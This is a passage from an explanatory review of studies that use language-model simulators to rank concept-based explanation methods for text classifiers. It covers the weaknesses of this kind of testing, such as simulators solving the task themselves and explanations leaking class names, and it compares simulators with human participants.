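The score is the share of predictions that match the model's answers. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues choose the 40 texts so that the model is wrong about half of them, and they compare each score with the score from a prompt without concepts.

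In one example, the concept "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth" counts towards "dentist", but so does "patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india". The second concept suggests that the model treats Indian names and places as evidence that someone is a dentist. A simulator that used this information could predict some of the model's mistakes, such as labelling an Indian physician as a dentist. But one of the test biographies describes a Dr Kumar who works at a dental clinic, so anyone could predict "dentist" without looking at the concepts.

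### The ranking and the anonymous classes

Some datasets are harder than others, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues compared methods in pairs, and only when everything else was the same. They counted how often each method won and ranked the methods by how many others they beat.

Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Treating individual neurons as concepts came fourth, and giving no explanation came fifth. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which compress the activations into as few directions as possible, did worse than no explanation. Matrix factorisation also came first with two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, in a smaller set of tests. In those tests, however, individual neurons beat sparse autoencoders for two of the three simulators.

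The concepts made no measurable difference to the scores when the classes had their real names. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues suspected that the simulator was not using the explanations and was classifying the texts itself, so they also ran versions with anonymous classes, in which "surgeon" became "Class_0". The simulator then had to infer what each class meant from the examples and concepts, and explanations clearly helped. The differences between methods come mainly from these versions.

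### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In September 2026, an overlapping team repeated the experiment with other classifiers and newer simulators and found broadly the same ranking (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*). Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and a variant of matrix factorisation did better than no explanation, and the two compression methods were again near the bottom. But with real class names, sparse autoencoders beat the other methods by only 0.013 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

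The simulators could often predict the classifier without learning anything about it. When they saw only the task description and the class names, they still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To interpret this number, let *r* be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and *e* the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Since half the test items are errors,

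score = 0.5*r* + 0.5*e*.

A simulator that always gives the correct answer has *r* = 1 and *e* = 0, so it scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires *r* + *e* = 1.4. Because *r* cannot exceed 1, the simulator must match at least 40% of the errors.

The simulator therefore cannot score 0.7 just by solving the task correctly. It must also make some of the same mistakes as the classifier, perhaps because some texts are ambiguous or some of the "correct" labels are wrong. With only two or three classes, the two will also sometimes give the same wrong answer by chance.

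The IMDB film reviews show more directly that the simulators were solving the task themselves. Given only the class names, every simulator chose the correct label more than 90% of the time. Across all prompts, the simulators agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, close to the 50% they would reach by always choosing the correct label.

Concepts raised the scores of three of the four simulators, generally by 1 to 3 percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. Other results also suggest that the content of the explanations hardly mattered. For a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's leading concept for "dentist" included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The leading concept from singular value decomposition was evidence against "dentist" and contained "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". The two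 methods still had the same average score on this task, 0.712.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues also explicitly told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when its own would differ. This generally lowered the scores. They conclude that simulators rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task, but they accept that this does not prove the simulators did not use the explanations. The explanations may also have added little to that knowledge.

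### Explanations that give away the class names

Replacing class names with labels such as Class_0 prevents the simulator from recognising the answer by its name, but an explanation can still reveal the name. To test this, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues created an explanation with one concept per class, named after the class. For example, it lists "surgeon" as a concept that counts towards Class_0, which reveals what Class_0 means but not how the classifier recognises surgeons.

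This explanation beat every tested method when the classes were anonymous. On average, it scored 0.022 higher than sparse autoencoders and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the classes had their real names and there was nothing to reveal, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation.

By subtraction, sparse autoencoders gained about 0.116 over no explanation. All of that gain could come from revealing the class names, though some of it may reflect real information about the classifier. The same problem may affect the original ranking. In the example prompt from the first study, which used matrix factorisation, nine of the ten occupations were named in the words for a concept that counted towards them. A method may therefore rank highly because its concepts are easy to translate into class names. Removing those names would not be enough, because "teeth" identifies the dentists almost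 as well as "dentist" does.

### Repairing the test

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues make five recommendations, each of which addresses a different weakness.

| Recommendation | What it repairs |
|---|---|
| Include more of the classifier's errors | Solving the task correctly earns less. If 75% of the items are errors, always giving the correct answer scores 0.25. |
| Include an explanation that only names the classes | The comparison shows how high a method could score just by revealing the names. |
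| Use several simulators, favour capable ones and report each separately | One unusual simulator, such as Llama-3.1-8B, cannot determine the result. |
| Repeat the test with many samples and report the size of the differences | Chance is less likely to decide the ranking. |
| Use new tasks or tasks with classes that are hard to tell apart | Simulators have less prior knowledge to fall back on. |

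The fourth recommendation matters because one test has only 20 predictions, so a score of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.10. That is several times larger than the differences between methods in tests with real class names. The replication used 50 sets of texts for this reason. The same study provides some support for the fifth recommendation, since explanations helped most when simulators had to distinguish similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

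Adding errors has a drawback when there are only two classes. If the simulator detects that 75% of the classifier's answers are wrong, it can score 0.75 by always giving the opposite of the correct answer. Extra errors also don't remove the mistakes that the simulator and the classifier share for unrelated reasons. The score without explanations must be the baseline, as in studies with people.

The replication used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they can also solve more tasks without them, so using stronger models would not necessarily improve the test.

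### How well simulators agree with people

Early evidence was encouraging. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed people and language models a model's explanation and asked what it implied about that model's answer to a related question. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, its explanation implies that it would also say penguins can fly. On factual questions, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.504 between two people, 0.486 between a person and GPT-4, and 0.339 between a person and GPT-3.

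GPT-4's answers therefore matched a person's almost as well as another person's did. But the researchers had designed the task around logical inference to reduce disagreement, and participants had to pass a qualifying test. The result shows that GPT-4 drew similar conclusions to people from a written explanation. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would learn a classifier's behavior from 20 examples as a person would.

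In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier human study with seven language models in place of the participants. That study compared two kinds of explanation for decisions about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or a chemical was safe. The best models reproduced six of its nine statistical outcomes. All the models did best on questions about predicting the system's output and worst on questions about confidence. The models, including the best-matching ones, may have seen the original study during training, and one replication with two similar kinds of explanation provides little evidence about concept-based explanations.

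People and simulators can also differ in how much an explanation helps them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When used as simulators, GPT-3.5 agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions about 60% of the time and the stronger GPT-4.1 about 57%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

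The simulators seemed to benefit much more from the explanations than people did, but the results aren't comparable because simulators could decline to answer, which counted as an error, whereas people had to guess. On one set of questions, step-by-step explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 48.8% to 69.3%, while people's accuracy on questions from the same source fell from 56% to 54%. Most of GPT-4.1's gain came from answering more often, since its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 82.6% to 86.8%.

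Research outside the study of explanations suggests that simulators reproduce the direction of an effect better than its size. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of news headlines. Labels from an AI fact-checker raised the ratings given by people and by all three models. The effect on GPT-5.2 was about the same size as the effect on people, but the effect on a small Llama model was more than 50 times too large.

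Hoq and Weninger also cite replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. The lower rate for interactions matters because the best explanation often depends on the task, as Rawshan and colleagues found with weights and decision trees. A simulation might correctly show that explanations help on average but be wrong about which one suits which task.

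Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that language models' answers can also differ notably from people's when a slight rewording changes a question's meaning. This happened even with a model trained on human answers to psychological experiments. They recommend checking language models against people in every new application. Nobody seems to have done this for concept-based explanations, and Poché, Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof people would rank the methods in the same order.

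### What a simulated study can support

Simulators are most useful for deciding what to test on people. Researchers can use them to check whether an explanation gives away the answer, or whether participants could predict the model's decisions just as well without it. They can also discard methods that repeatedly do worse than no explanation. They need to be more cautious about discarding a method that shows no gain with real class names, because the simulator may have ignored information that people would use.

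Small differences in the ranking should not decide which method goes forward. If individual people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as in the earlier example, a study would need about 800 people in each group for a difference of 1.5 points to be twice its standard error. When two methods are that close, it makes more sense to choose the one with shorter or clearer explanations. Including one low-ranked method in the human study would help test whether the simulators' ranking holds for people.

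A simulated study cannot show how many concepts people can handle. The simulator has access to the whole prompt of about 2,000 tokens, including every example and concept, and it doesn't get tired or bored. ConSim's best results often came from large sets of extracted concepts, although the prompts showed only the important ones, but Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants overlooked more concepts as the list grew. Shortening the prompt would not reproduce this, because people forget and skip things selectively.

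*CoAX* (2026) instead observes the strategies people use when they predict an AI's output from an explanation, builds a cognitive model of those strategies, and checks it in a second study with people. Such a model could show whether an explanation fails and why, but it still needs human data. Concept-based explanations of images would also need new human data, because ConSim's concepts are lists of words, and a simulator given the words "striped chest" doesn't have to find the stripes in a photograph.
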